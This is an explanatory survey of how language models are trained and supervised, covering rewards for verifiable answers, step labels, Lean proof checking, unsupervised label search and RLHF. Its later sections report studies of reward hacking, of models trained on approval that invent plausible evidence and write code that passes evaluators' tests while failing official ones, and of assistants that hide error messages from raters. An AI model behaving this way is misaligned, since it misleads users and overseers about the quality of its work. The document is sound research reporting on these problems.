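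Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the base model can produce plausible attempts because it has been exposed to human reasoning. The reward is useless without such attempts. If a model solves a question 15.6% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has a 93% chance of containing a right answer. If it solves the question once in 100,000 attempts, only about one group of 16 in 6,000 will contain one. A network with random settings would almost never produce a right answer.

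Perhaps, then, the rewards only taught the model to find solutions it could already produce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of this is

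1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

In a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 3% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 16.5%. With 128 attempts, the base model almost always solves the first problem and has a 98% chance of solving the second, while the trained model still solves only the first.

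Yue and colleagues found that on every maths test they used, trained models did better with one attempt, but base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On one test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses explain little of this. The researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 school-level problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them.

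Self-play had similarly narrowed the range of moves that AlphaGo's network considered. In both cases, training for success made the model concentrate on what already worked.

This is good evidence that the training in these experiments was mostly elicitation. But the maths models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek's. Pass@k also counts a right answer even if a user couldn't pick it out from 128 different ones, so a model that gets a new problem right first time is much more useful. The result also doesn't support using human solutions. Yue and colleagues found that a model could acquire new ways of reasoning by imitating a stronger teacher, but the teacher was another model.

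Later work disputes how general the finding is. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as a success only if its answer was right and another model judged its reasoning correct. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME problems even with 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues had checked reasoning by hand, which is more trustworthy, but they did so for only a few problems. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a small model for longer and on more varied tasks. The trained model solved some problems that its base model failed to solve in any number of attempts.

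*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) helps reconcile these results. It used artificial problems, so the researchers controlled everything the models had seen. Training with rewards extended what a model could do with 128 attempts only if its earlier training had left room for improvement and the new problems were hard for it but not out of reach. This is unsurprising given the formula for relative advantage, since a model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong or all right. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that a suitable curriculum of training problems can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

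### Labels for each step

Rewarding a model for its final answer can also reinforce bad reasoning. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. The same method turns 13/39 into 1/9, but the correct answer is 1/3. Scoring only the final answer, known as outcome supervision, gives the pupil full marks for the first fraction. Process supervision scores every step and would mark the crossing-out as wrong.

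*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, is the best-known evidence for human step labels. They collected about 800,000 judgments of individual steps in model-written solutions and trained a second model to predict whether each step was correct. To score a whole solution, they multiplied the probabilities for its steps, so ten steps at 95% each give about 60%. They then had a model write up to 1,860 solutions to each competition problem and picked the one with the highest score. This solved 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for a scorer trained only on final answers and 70% for a majority vote. The two scorers had different training data, but step labels also did better in smaller experiments that controlled for this.

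People could label worked solutions in mathematics because checking a line of algebra is much easier than finding the solution. A labeller who knows the subject will usually judge the line correctly.

DeepSeek nevertheless avoided learned scorers for reasoning tasks, whether they judged steps or whole answers. Guo and colleagues cite the resources needed to retrain the scorer and the risk of reward hacking, in which a model learns to produce whatever the scorer overrates. This is consistent with the OpenAI result, because Lightman and colleagues used their scorer only to choose among solutions from a fixed model, which could not learn the scorer's weaknesses. DeepSeek's model would have had thousands of updates in which to learn them. DeepSeek did use a learned reward for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 updates, because using it for longer could lead to reward hacking.

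The answer-matching approach has since spread widely. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quotes a researcher who calls R1 "quite influential". Process supervision is still used, but it depends less on people marking each line. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* used artificial problems in which a program could check every step, and found that rewarding correct steps reduced reward hacking.

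Human marking remains useful when a problem has no final answer to check. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek asked experts to score complete proofs, then trained a model to predict the scores and point out faults. They used this model to reward another model for writing better proofs. Because the scoring model might report faults that weren't there, they also trained a model to check its criticisms. In the last rounds of training, automatic scoring replaced the experts.

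### What a formal proof replaces

Guo and colleagues left proofs out of R1's training questions because it is difficult to determine whether a proof is correct. If the task is to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, the conclusion is already known, so the answer to be checked is the argument itself.

Experts can grade proofs, but only slowly. In June 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao said of olympiad proofs, "You can't hire enough humans to grade those". The following month, an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard, with three former medallists grading its work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. Research proofs are even harder to grade. OpenAI tried ten research problems in early 2026 and noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

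A proof assistant can do part of the work of checking proofs. In Lean, the most prominent one, someone writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language, and a program checks that each step follows from the ones before. This provides a checkable reward for proofs, which DeepMind used to train AlphaProof. People still translated the 2024 olympiad problems into Lean by hand before AlphaProof attempted them.

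Lean can't detect a mistake in how a theorem was translated into formal language, because it has no access to what the author meant. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, we can write them as 2m and 2n, so that their sum is 2(m + n). If someone mistakenly defines "even" as "divisible by four", the proof becomes 4m + 4n = 4(m + n). Lean accepts this proof because every step is valid, even though the theorem is now about multiples of four.

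On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some results without one could contain errors.

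The warning was soon justified. A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Proof assistants are built to catch such errors, which a tired referee can easily miss. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be right or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the proofs that Lean had not checked.

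Even with a Lean proof, somebody has to confirm that it proves what the manuscript claims. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for moving fluids, together with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof does not match the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a real solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Either way, the formal check didn't verify the written proof.

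Lean also can't be used to check whether a theorem is new or worth having. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve. Without them, nobody outside the company can see which kinds of problem the model fails on. Published chemistry similarly leaves out the reactions that didn't work.

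The manuscripts are also hard to read. According to Infobae, Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop, although Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought that those he had looked at did better at citing other authors. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript about a favourite problem. DeepSeek had treated readability as a matter of user experience, and for a competition answer it mostly is. But mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true so that they can use the idea elsewhere, which requires being able to follow the proof.

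## Guessing an author's gender: labels barely better than chance

Many questions have no recorded answer or proof assistant to check a model against, and the people who would label them do little better than guess. A language model may still have learned how to answer such questions from its training text. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested this on pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, where the task was to say which post the man wrote. The bloggers had reported their own gender, so each pair has a true answer. The researchers chose this task because they wanted one that language models do well and people do badly.

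Five hired annotators, all native speakers with extensive experience of reading and writing, were right 53.8% of the time on 48 pairs meant for training and 60% of the time on 100 test pairs. The first figure matches 129 correct answers out of 240 judgments. If those judgments are independent, a 95% interval runs from 47% to 60%, so the training labels may be no better than coin flips. The interval for the test pairs could be as wide as 50% to 70%, depending on how often the annotators made the same mistakes.

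The model was right on 79.7% of test pairs using its own labels and on 80.5% using true labels. It did worse when the researchers put the human labels in its prompt. This is unsurprising, because a label that is right 53.8% of the time carries about 0.004 bits of information. All 240 judgments together carry about one bit, as much as the true answer for a single pair.

This is a weak test of human guidance, though, because thousands of labels from the same people could still have been useful unless they shared false stereotypes about how men and women write.

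### Searching for labels that fit together

The method is called internal coherence maximization, or ICM. It looks for a set of labels in which each label is easy to guess from the others. To measure this, it puts all the labelled examples except one in the model's prompt and reads off the probability that the model gives to the missing label. It repeats this for every example and adds up the logarithms:

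P = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples),

where xᵢ is an example and yᵢ is its label. This is the mutual predictability of the labels. It is high when they all follow one pattern that the model has learned.

Labelling everything "true" would also make each label easy to guess. ICM therefore counts contradictions, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. If I is that count, the score of a set of labels is

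U = αP − I,

where α sets how much predictability matters. Wen and colleagues started with α at 50 and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30.

Their paper illustrates the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

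Unit tests are small programs that check whether code works, and hacking them means passing them without solving the problem. The four statements can be labelled true or false in 16 ways. Exactly one of the first two must be true, and exactly one of the last two, so only four labellings avoid contradictions. The table shows scores for three of those four, and for the labelling with every statement marked true. The probabilities are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

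| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the rest | P | I | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −102 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −241 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14 |

Among the labellings without contradictions, the sensible one scores highest by a wide margin. The third row scores badly because it labels both honesty and cheating harmless, which doesn't match any idea of harm the model is likely to have learned. But the last row has the best score of all, even though the formula counts each of its two contradictions twice, because the penalty is too small with α at 50. Wen and colleagues also found that searching only for a high score left many contradictions, so ICM repairs them directly as well.

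Even 100 examples have 2¹⁰⁰ possible labellings, far too many to try. The search therefore builds up the labels gradually:

1. Give a few examples, typically eight, random labels and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, which may already have a label, and give it the label that the model finds most likely given the rest.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of labelling the two examples involved and keep the one with the highest score.
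4. Keep the change if U rises. If U changes by a negative amount Δ, keep it with probability exp(Δ/T), where the "temperature" T starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on.

The last step lets the search escape from a bad start. At first, the search accepts about 61% of changes that lower the score by 5. After 2,560 steps, T has fallen to about 1.1, and the search accepts about 1% of such changes. In one test, the researchers made all the initial labels wrong, and accuracy fell only moderately.

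U doesn't measure whether labels are true. If a model had learned about mushrooms from the foraging club's newsletters, labels based on cap colour would be consistent and very easy to predict from each other, so ICM would probably settle on the colour rule. ICM can only beat human labels if the model has learned the right pattern and labels that follow it score higher on U than labels that follow the popular mistakes.

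### Results on other tasks

Wen and colleagues also tried three standard datasets. In GSM8K, the model marks solutions to school maths problems. In TruthfulQA, it judges answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. In Alpaca, it chooses the more helpful and harmless of two answers to a user's request. The table compares models trained on their own labels with models trained on the labels supplied with each dataset.

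| Dataset | Supplied labels | Model's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% (true labels) | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% (true labels) | 90.9% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% (one person's choice per example) | 68.0% |

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, found that some information about the right answers may have leaked into the method on TruthfulQA, which otherwise could have been the best evidence that a model can avoid errors people share. For this dataset, the method's consistency rule required two answers to the same question to have matching labels whenever their true labels matched. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government, and several of the answers are wrong. The rule forces the search to label those answers either all true or all false. Since they contradict each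 other, "all false" is the obvious choice, even for a model that doesn't know which city is right.

Alpaca doesn't test for errors that annotators share, because the "true" answer to each test question is the majority vote of four people. If all four believed the same false claim, the test would count their mistake as correct. Each training example has only one person's choice, and the model's advantage of 2.5 points, or about 23 of the 933 test questions, shows that its labels were less noisy than a single annotator's.

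Wen and colleagues also compared the model's labels with true labels that they had randomly corrupted to the same accuracy. The model's labels worked substantially better, which is surprising because their errors were presumably more systematic, and systematic errors usually do more damage than random ones. A likely explanation is that the model's labels are mostly wrong on examples it would have got wrong anyway, so those errors do little harm, while random errors also spoil examples it would have got right.

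### An assistant trained without human labels

The most ambitious test used Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. Wen and colleagues had the pretrained model label which answer in each of 5,000 pairs was "more helpful, harmless, and honest", and trained a reward model on those labels. They trained a second reward model on the high-quality human labels that Anthropic uses for its products. They then used each reward model to train an assistant. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code.

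Those scores came from a third reward model, the one Anthropic uses in producing Claude 4 Opus. Wen and colleagues don't say what data it was trained on. If it was trained on human preferences, the tie shows that a model of human judgment rates both assistants equally. That is quite impressive for the assistant trained without human labels, and useful to a company that wants to spend less on annotators. But the reward model would then miss any mistake shared by the people who gave those preferences. If it was trained partly on other models' judgments, it might give higher scores to an assistant trained on labels from a related model.

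Wen and colleagues made a stronger claim in the first version of the paper, from June 2025. They reported that an assistant based on a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, won 60% of comparisons with its human-supervised counterpart, again judged by a production reward model. The later version replaced this experiment with the one that ended in a tie.

Human labels still helped in some tests of the reward models themselves. With Claude 4 Sonnet, training on 5,000 of the model's own labels worked better than training on 512 human labels, but worse on average than training on 5,000 human labels. On two difficult test sets, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. Careful annotators had apparently supplied information that this search could not find in the model.

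### Simpler methods and failed replications

Shrivastava and colleagues studied which parts of ICM matter. In one of their methods, bootstrapping, they prompted the model for labels, put those labels in the prompt, and prompted it again. On the gender task, versions that also removed contradictions or kept only the most confident labels matched the accuracy of prompts with true labels. On Alpaca, a prompt with a single randomly labeled example worked nearly as well as one with many correctly labeled examples, so the examples seem mainly to have shown the model what kind of question it was answering.

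They also found that the model was right about 75% of the time on the gender task with no examples, whereas Wen and colleagues had reported about 65%. Part of the difference may come from a stray space at the end of the original prompts. The model produces a word together with the space before it, so a prompt that already ends in a space makes a number more likely to come next than "True" or "False". With true labels in the prompt, accuracy was about 78%. By these figures, choosing good labels added about three percentage points, compared with 15 in the original study. The model still has a large advantage over people, but little of it came from ICM.

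Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results with the published code, even though the original researchers had confirmed the settings. On the gender task, label accuracy rose to about 65% and then drifted down to 60%. On Alpaca, it reached about 75% before collapsing to 46%. Stopping the search at its peak would require true labels, and the method is meant for cases where nobody has them. A researcher who supervised follow-up work commented on the announcement of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* that they were "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing".

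The claim that a model's own labels are as good as true ones also depends on the amount of data. The original tests used fewer than 3,000 training examples. When Shrivastava and colleagues trained on the full GSM8K and Alpaca datasets, which are more than ten times larger, true labels improved accuracy by about ten points. The simple unsupervised methods improved less, if at all, and some fell to around 50–55%. The researchers did not test ICM on the larger sets. A model's own labels mostly repeat what it already does, so adding more of them corrects it less than adding true labels can.

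### When a student copies its teacher

ICM discards weak human labels altogether. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the 2023 study that put small models in the role of human supervisors, kept the weak labels and relied on a stronger model to see past their mistakes. Each small model first trained on true labels, then labelled new examples for a much larger model to learn from. The researchers measured success by the performance gap recovered:

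PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the score of the larger model when it trains on true labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that does no better than its teacher gets 0.

The students consistently beat their teachers, but by how much depended on the task:

- **Language.** Across 22 datasets on subjects such as ethics and common sense, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supplied the labels. An extra term in training that encouraged confident answers raised this to nearly 80%.
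- **Chess puzzles.** The best results came from a chain of models, each supervising a slightly stronger one.
- **Reward modelling.** On predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people prefer, the students remained far below the ceiling, even with the best method.

The weakest result was on the task closest to the way companies use human judgments.

A high PGR can also overstate the teacher's contribution. If we treat the annotators in the gender study as the teacher, ICM has a PGR of (79.7 − 60)/(80.5 − 60) ≈ 0.96, although it never used their labels. Nearly all of that gain comes from what the model had already learned.

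A student trained to match its teacher's labels can beat the teacher only if something stops it from matching them completely. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), earlier explanations assumed the student had some advantage, such as greater capacity, a stronger penalty on complicated solutions, or training that stopped early. The paper argues that a shortage of examples can be enough. In its simplest case, teacher and student are the same kind of linear model, but the student is trained on the teacher's labels for only m new inputs. If m is smaller than the number of adjustable weights, those labels don't determine all of the teacher's weights, so the student cannot copy the teacher exactly.

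A student model that copies its teacher imperfectly will do better than the teacher only if it misses more of the teacher's errors than of its correct answers. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) relate the student's expected gain to how much it disagrees with its teacher. They find that a gain is more likely when the student comes close to an average over possible teachers, though that average would still contain any mistake common to all of them.

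*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analysed a simple image classifier teaching a more flexible one. When data was plentiful, the student first corrected some of the teacher's labels, but its performance could then deteriorate if training went on too long. In the most favourable case theorists have found, the student's error can scale as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth would cut the student's to a hundredth. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows this for a particular kind of two-layer network and target, and also identifies conditions in which the student doesn't improve on its teacher at all.

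Large models may copy human mistakes more easily than those of a small model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* warns that a large language model has probably learned a lot about how people think but little about how a small model goes wrong. GPT-4 would have to learn a new and rather arbitrary pattern to reproduce a small model's errors, whereas popular misconceptions already appear throughout its training text. Success with small models as teachers may therefore make human supervision look safer than it is.

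Later methods try to avoid copying the weaker model. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that direct imitation lowers a strong student's performance and damages abilities it already has. The method instead compares the outputs of two weaker models, one better at the task than the other. It applies the difference to the student's original model and uses the result as the teacher. The student learns which way to change while still starting from its own ability.

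### Training on easy examples

Another way to avoid bad labels is to label only what people can judge reliably. In easy-to-hard generalisation, a model learns from easy examples with correct labels, and the developers hope it will apply the same standard to hard ones. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried an extreme version in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a language model's internal representation as input, to separate true from false statements about which of two numbers is larger. They used it on harder tasks, including judging whether a series of computer commands was malicious.

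This probe was trained only on comparisons of numbers, yet with a 70-billion-parameter model it separated malicious from safe commands with an AUC of 0.87. With an 8-billion-parameter model its AUC was 0.67, lower than the 0.75 reached by a method that used unlabelled commands, half of them malicious. Easy labels can therefore transfer surprisingly far, but in this test they did so only in the larger model.

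Even correct labels on easy examples can't distinguish the truth from what people believe, because the two are the same on those examples. In the mushroom example, colour gives the right answer for 800 of the 1,000 mushrooms. If the club trained a model only on those 800, with every label correct, the labels would fit the colour rule and a real poison detector equally well. Which rule the model applied to the other 200 would depend on its inductive bias.

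### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues designed one task so that their method, ICM, would fail. They imagined a person who likes any poem that mentions the sun, and generated pairs of poems, only one of which mentioned it. They asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the preference has nothing to do with what the model has learned about good poetry.

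Because the target here is the person's taste, the obvious remedies are to collect human labels or to state that the person likes poems about the sun. Wen and colleagues accept that people still have to describe what they want and check that the model interprets it correctly. ICM replaces the labelling between those two steps.

### Stress tests from 2026

Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual test datasets are too convenient. In these datasets, truth is the most prominent difference between examples, true and false cases are about equally common, and every question has an answer. They built datasets without these properties and used them to test prompting methods and probes. They used bootstrapping in place of ICM because they had found that it was similarly accurate and needed much less compute.

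For the first test, the researchers took pairs of maths solutions, one right and one wrong, and added a line saying that a professor had given the answer from one of them, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten points. Adding exclamation marks and question marks to a random solution usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense by less than two. The effect of the professor's opinion matters for any task where people hold confident but mistaken beliefs, because a method that looks for the clearest pattern could find what experts think before it finds the truth.

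On political statements, most methods followed political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. The exceptions averaged many probes, each based on a different direction in the model's representation. Averaging helped in some cases, as did combining unsupervised methods with easy labelled examples, but neither was reliable.

The second test varied the balance of the data. In practice, someone looking for malicious commands would have mostly harmless ones to train on. When 99% or all of the training commands were safe, every method that used them had an AUC of 0.75 or less. But on the maths problems, the researchers were surprised to find that some probes did as well or better when every training solution was wrong. Those probes did significantly worse when every solution was right.

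For the third test, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give the opinions scores in the middle, between true and false. To measure this, they calculated what share of the overall variance in the scores came from within the maths problems:

½ Var(maths) / Var(all scores),

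with both kinds of statement counted equally. Suppose the two kinds have the same average score. If the variance is 4 for maths and 4 for politics, the share is 50%, and the method is equally confident about both. If the variance for politics is only 0.2, the share is about 95%. Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, including some that were good at the maths. Someone reading their scores would see similar confidence in a correct sum and in an opinion about guns.

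Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that mixing arithmetic with politics is artificial, and that they didn't test weak-to-strong training or methods that retrain the whole model. If a company used such a method to look for AI systems breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice, it would have no labels to check the method against, and might learn only after serious harm that the method didn't work.

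## Human approval of answers that people cannot check

The usual way to train an assistant is to ask people which of two answers they prefer, then make answers like the preferred one more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People can compare answers to almost any question, including questions that no rule can score and questions they couldn't answer themselves. When they can't tell which answer is right, they pick the one that looks right, so training favours answers that look right.

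### From choices to a reward

RLHF starts by turning people's choices into scores. It uses a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the chance that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

This is the formula from the backflip study in another form. Here the reward model reads a question and an answer and returns a score, and a lead of 1 means a 73% chance that the person chooses the higher-scoring answer. The training penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the person chose, so it is 0.31 if that probability was 73% and 1.31 if it was 27%.

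With enough comparisons, people's choices determine every score up to a constant, because each probability of choosing one answer over another corresponds to exactly one difference in scores. But nothing in the formula depends on whether an answer is right, so a reward model that fits people perfectly predicts which answer they will choose, even when that answer is wrong.

The assistant then trains to earn high scores without straying too far from how it answered before. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models*, write the goal as the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the answers have drifted. They point out that this method implicitly assumes perfect preference data. If training fully succeeds, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

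(old probability) × exp(r / β),

which has the same form as the rule for the Diplomacy agent that stayed close to human play.

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether the brown mushroom in a photograph is safe to eat. The correct answer is that brown mushrooms are sometimes poisonous and a photograph can't settle it. The wrong answer claims that brown caps are safe and cites a survey of 4,000 mushrooms that doesn't exist. A hundred members of a foraging club compare the two. Twenty look for the survey, fail to find it and choose the correct answer. The other 80 don't check, and 56 of them prefer the confident answer with the statistics. The wrong answer wins by 56 votes to 44, so its score is higher by log(56/44) ≈ 0.24.

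Before training, the assistant gives the correct answer 75% of the time. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by exp(0.24/0.1) ≈ 11, so the trained assistant gives the correct answer only 21% of the time.

If the vote had instead favored the correct answer 56 to 44, the same training would have raised the assistant's accuracy from 75% to 97%. RLHF turns a slight majority preference into a strong tendency in the model, which is very useful when the majority is right.

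### Training a model to convince its evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval leads models to mislead real evaluators. It separates three things that a reward could measure: whether an answer is correct, whether a person approves of it, and whether a reward model predicts that a person will approve. A model that exploits only the reward model's mistakes often produces obviously bad answers, such as a barely readable summary that scores well, and people reject them. But if the reward model has inherited people's weaknesses, the answers that exploit it may fool people too.

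Wen and colleagues used two tasks. The first used passages of about 5,000 tokens from a reading test called QuALITY. The model had to choose between two answers to a question about the passage and argue for its choice. Groups of three to five people working without a time limit had established the correct answers. The second task was to write programs for problems from APPS, a collection with an average of 34 tests per problem.

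The researchers trained the reading model in two ways. One used a reward model based on people's judgments of arguments about QuALITY passages. The other used a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. For programming, there weren't enough human judgments to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded the model for writing programs that passed the two easiest tests. Evaluators in a pilot study had checked programs in a similar way, writing an average of 2.4 simple tests for each.

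Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. They had three minutes for each question and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it and write tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. Each setting used 250 questions.

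| | Reading, specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely increased in any of the three settings. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the evaluators were judging answers that had become more convincing but no more correct. With the specific reward, they were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

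The evaluators' comments help explain why. The original reading model often contradicted itself or invented evidence that made no sense. After training, it still invented evidence, but its evidence was more plausible and its arguments more consistent. One evaluator agreed with an answer about academic publishing partly because of economic statistics that the model had made up. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the official ones.

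Carelessness doesn't explain the difference, because the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, accuracy improved and evaluators accepted far fewer wrong answers than after RLHF.

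### How much depended on the set-up

A passage of 5,000 tokens has roughly 3,700 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The evaluators had three minutes and used all of them, so they mostly couldn't do a task that people can do with more time. The time limit alone can't explain why the trained model misled them more, because it was the same before and after training. But with an hour for each question, the evaluators might have caught most of the invented evidence from both models. Wen and colleagues took their limits from earlier studies and didn't vary them.

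A more serious objection is that the models in the reading task were given little or none of the passage. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, went through the code and found that neither reward model had access to it. Each was given only the question, the two options and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the passage. The model in training was given only a short extract, cut off after about 480 tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the extracts with the full passages, and estimate that 86–88% of the extracts didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

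They first reproduced the original training result with the general reward model. The reward rose, accuracy fell slightly, and the trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time. Then they switched to a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but restored the missing-information problem, accuracy stayed close to chance.

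Wen told Chandna and colleagues that the reward model was deliberately not given the whole passage, because the human judges in an earlier study had not seen it all either. They replied that those judges had other ways of checking the arguments, and that the paper doesn't mention this design choice. They also found that the programming set-up cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

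Chandna and colleagues replicated only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluation, so a model that is right 72% of the time could still have become more convincing when it is wrong. But the result weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF trains models to mislead people. It is also good evidence for training on human preferences, since a reward model built from ordinary users' votes was enough to raise accuracy by 23 points once the relevant facts were available.

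The original experiment is still relevant to tasks that people can't check, because it shows what can happen when a model can't find the right answer and its judge can't recognise one. Chandna and colleagues consider those conditions unrealistic for training a model to read stories, but the same conditions would be hard to avoid in a field where nobody knows the answers.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

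*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes mathematically what RLHF does when raters see only some of what the assistant did. The raters are otherwise ideal, in that they know what they want and choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Because they have to guess what they didn't see, they score each piece of work by its average value over everything they think might have happened. Standard RLHF treats that estimate as the true value.

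For example, an assistant tries to install a program on someone's computer, and the rater sees only a log of messages. The installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6 and appears in the log. A failure that leaves an error message is worth −4. If the assistant suppresses the message, the log is empty and the failure is worth −5, because it is harder to repair. The log is also empty if the assistant never tries, which is worth 0. A rater who sees an empty log thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure, and so values the empty log at 0.2 × (−5) = −1.

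| What the assistant does | True average value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −1 |

Training on this rater's choices teaches the assistant to hide errors. Showing errors would look better only if the rater were more than 80% sure that an empty log meant a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues call hiding errors in this way deceptive inflation, meaning that the assistant makes raters overestimate its results more than the best behaviour would, and looks better to them as a result. Their definition doesn't require the assistant to intend anything.

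The opposite failure is overjustification, in which the assistant sacrifices too much value to make good work visible. Suppose another program always installs successfully, which is worth 6, but leaves no message. The assistant can produce a long log that proves the installation worked, but this reduces the value to 4 because the user has to wade through the log. A suspicious rater who sees an empty log thinks there is only a 30% chance that the assistant did the work, and so values it at 1.8. The same rater values the installation with the long log at its true worth of 4, so training favours it over the silent installation, which is worth more. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next step.

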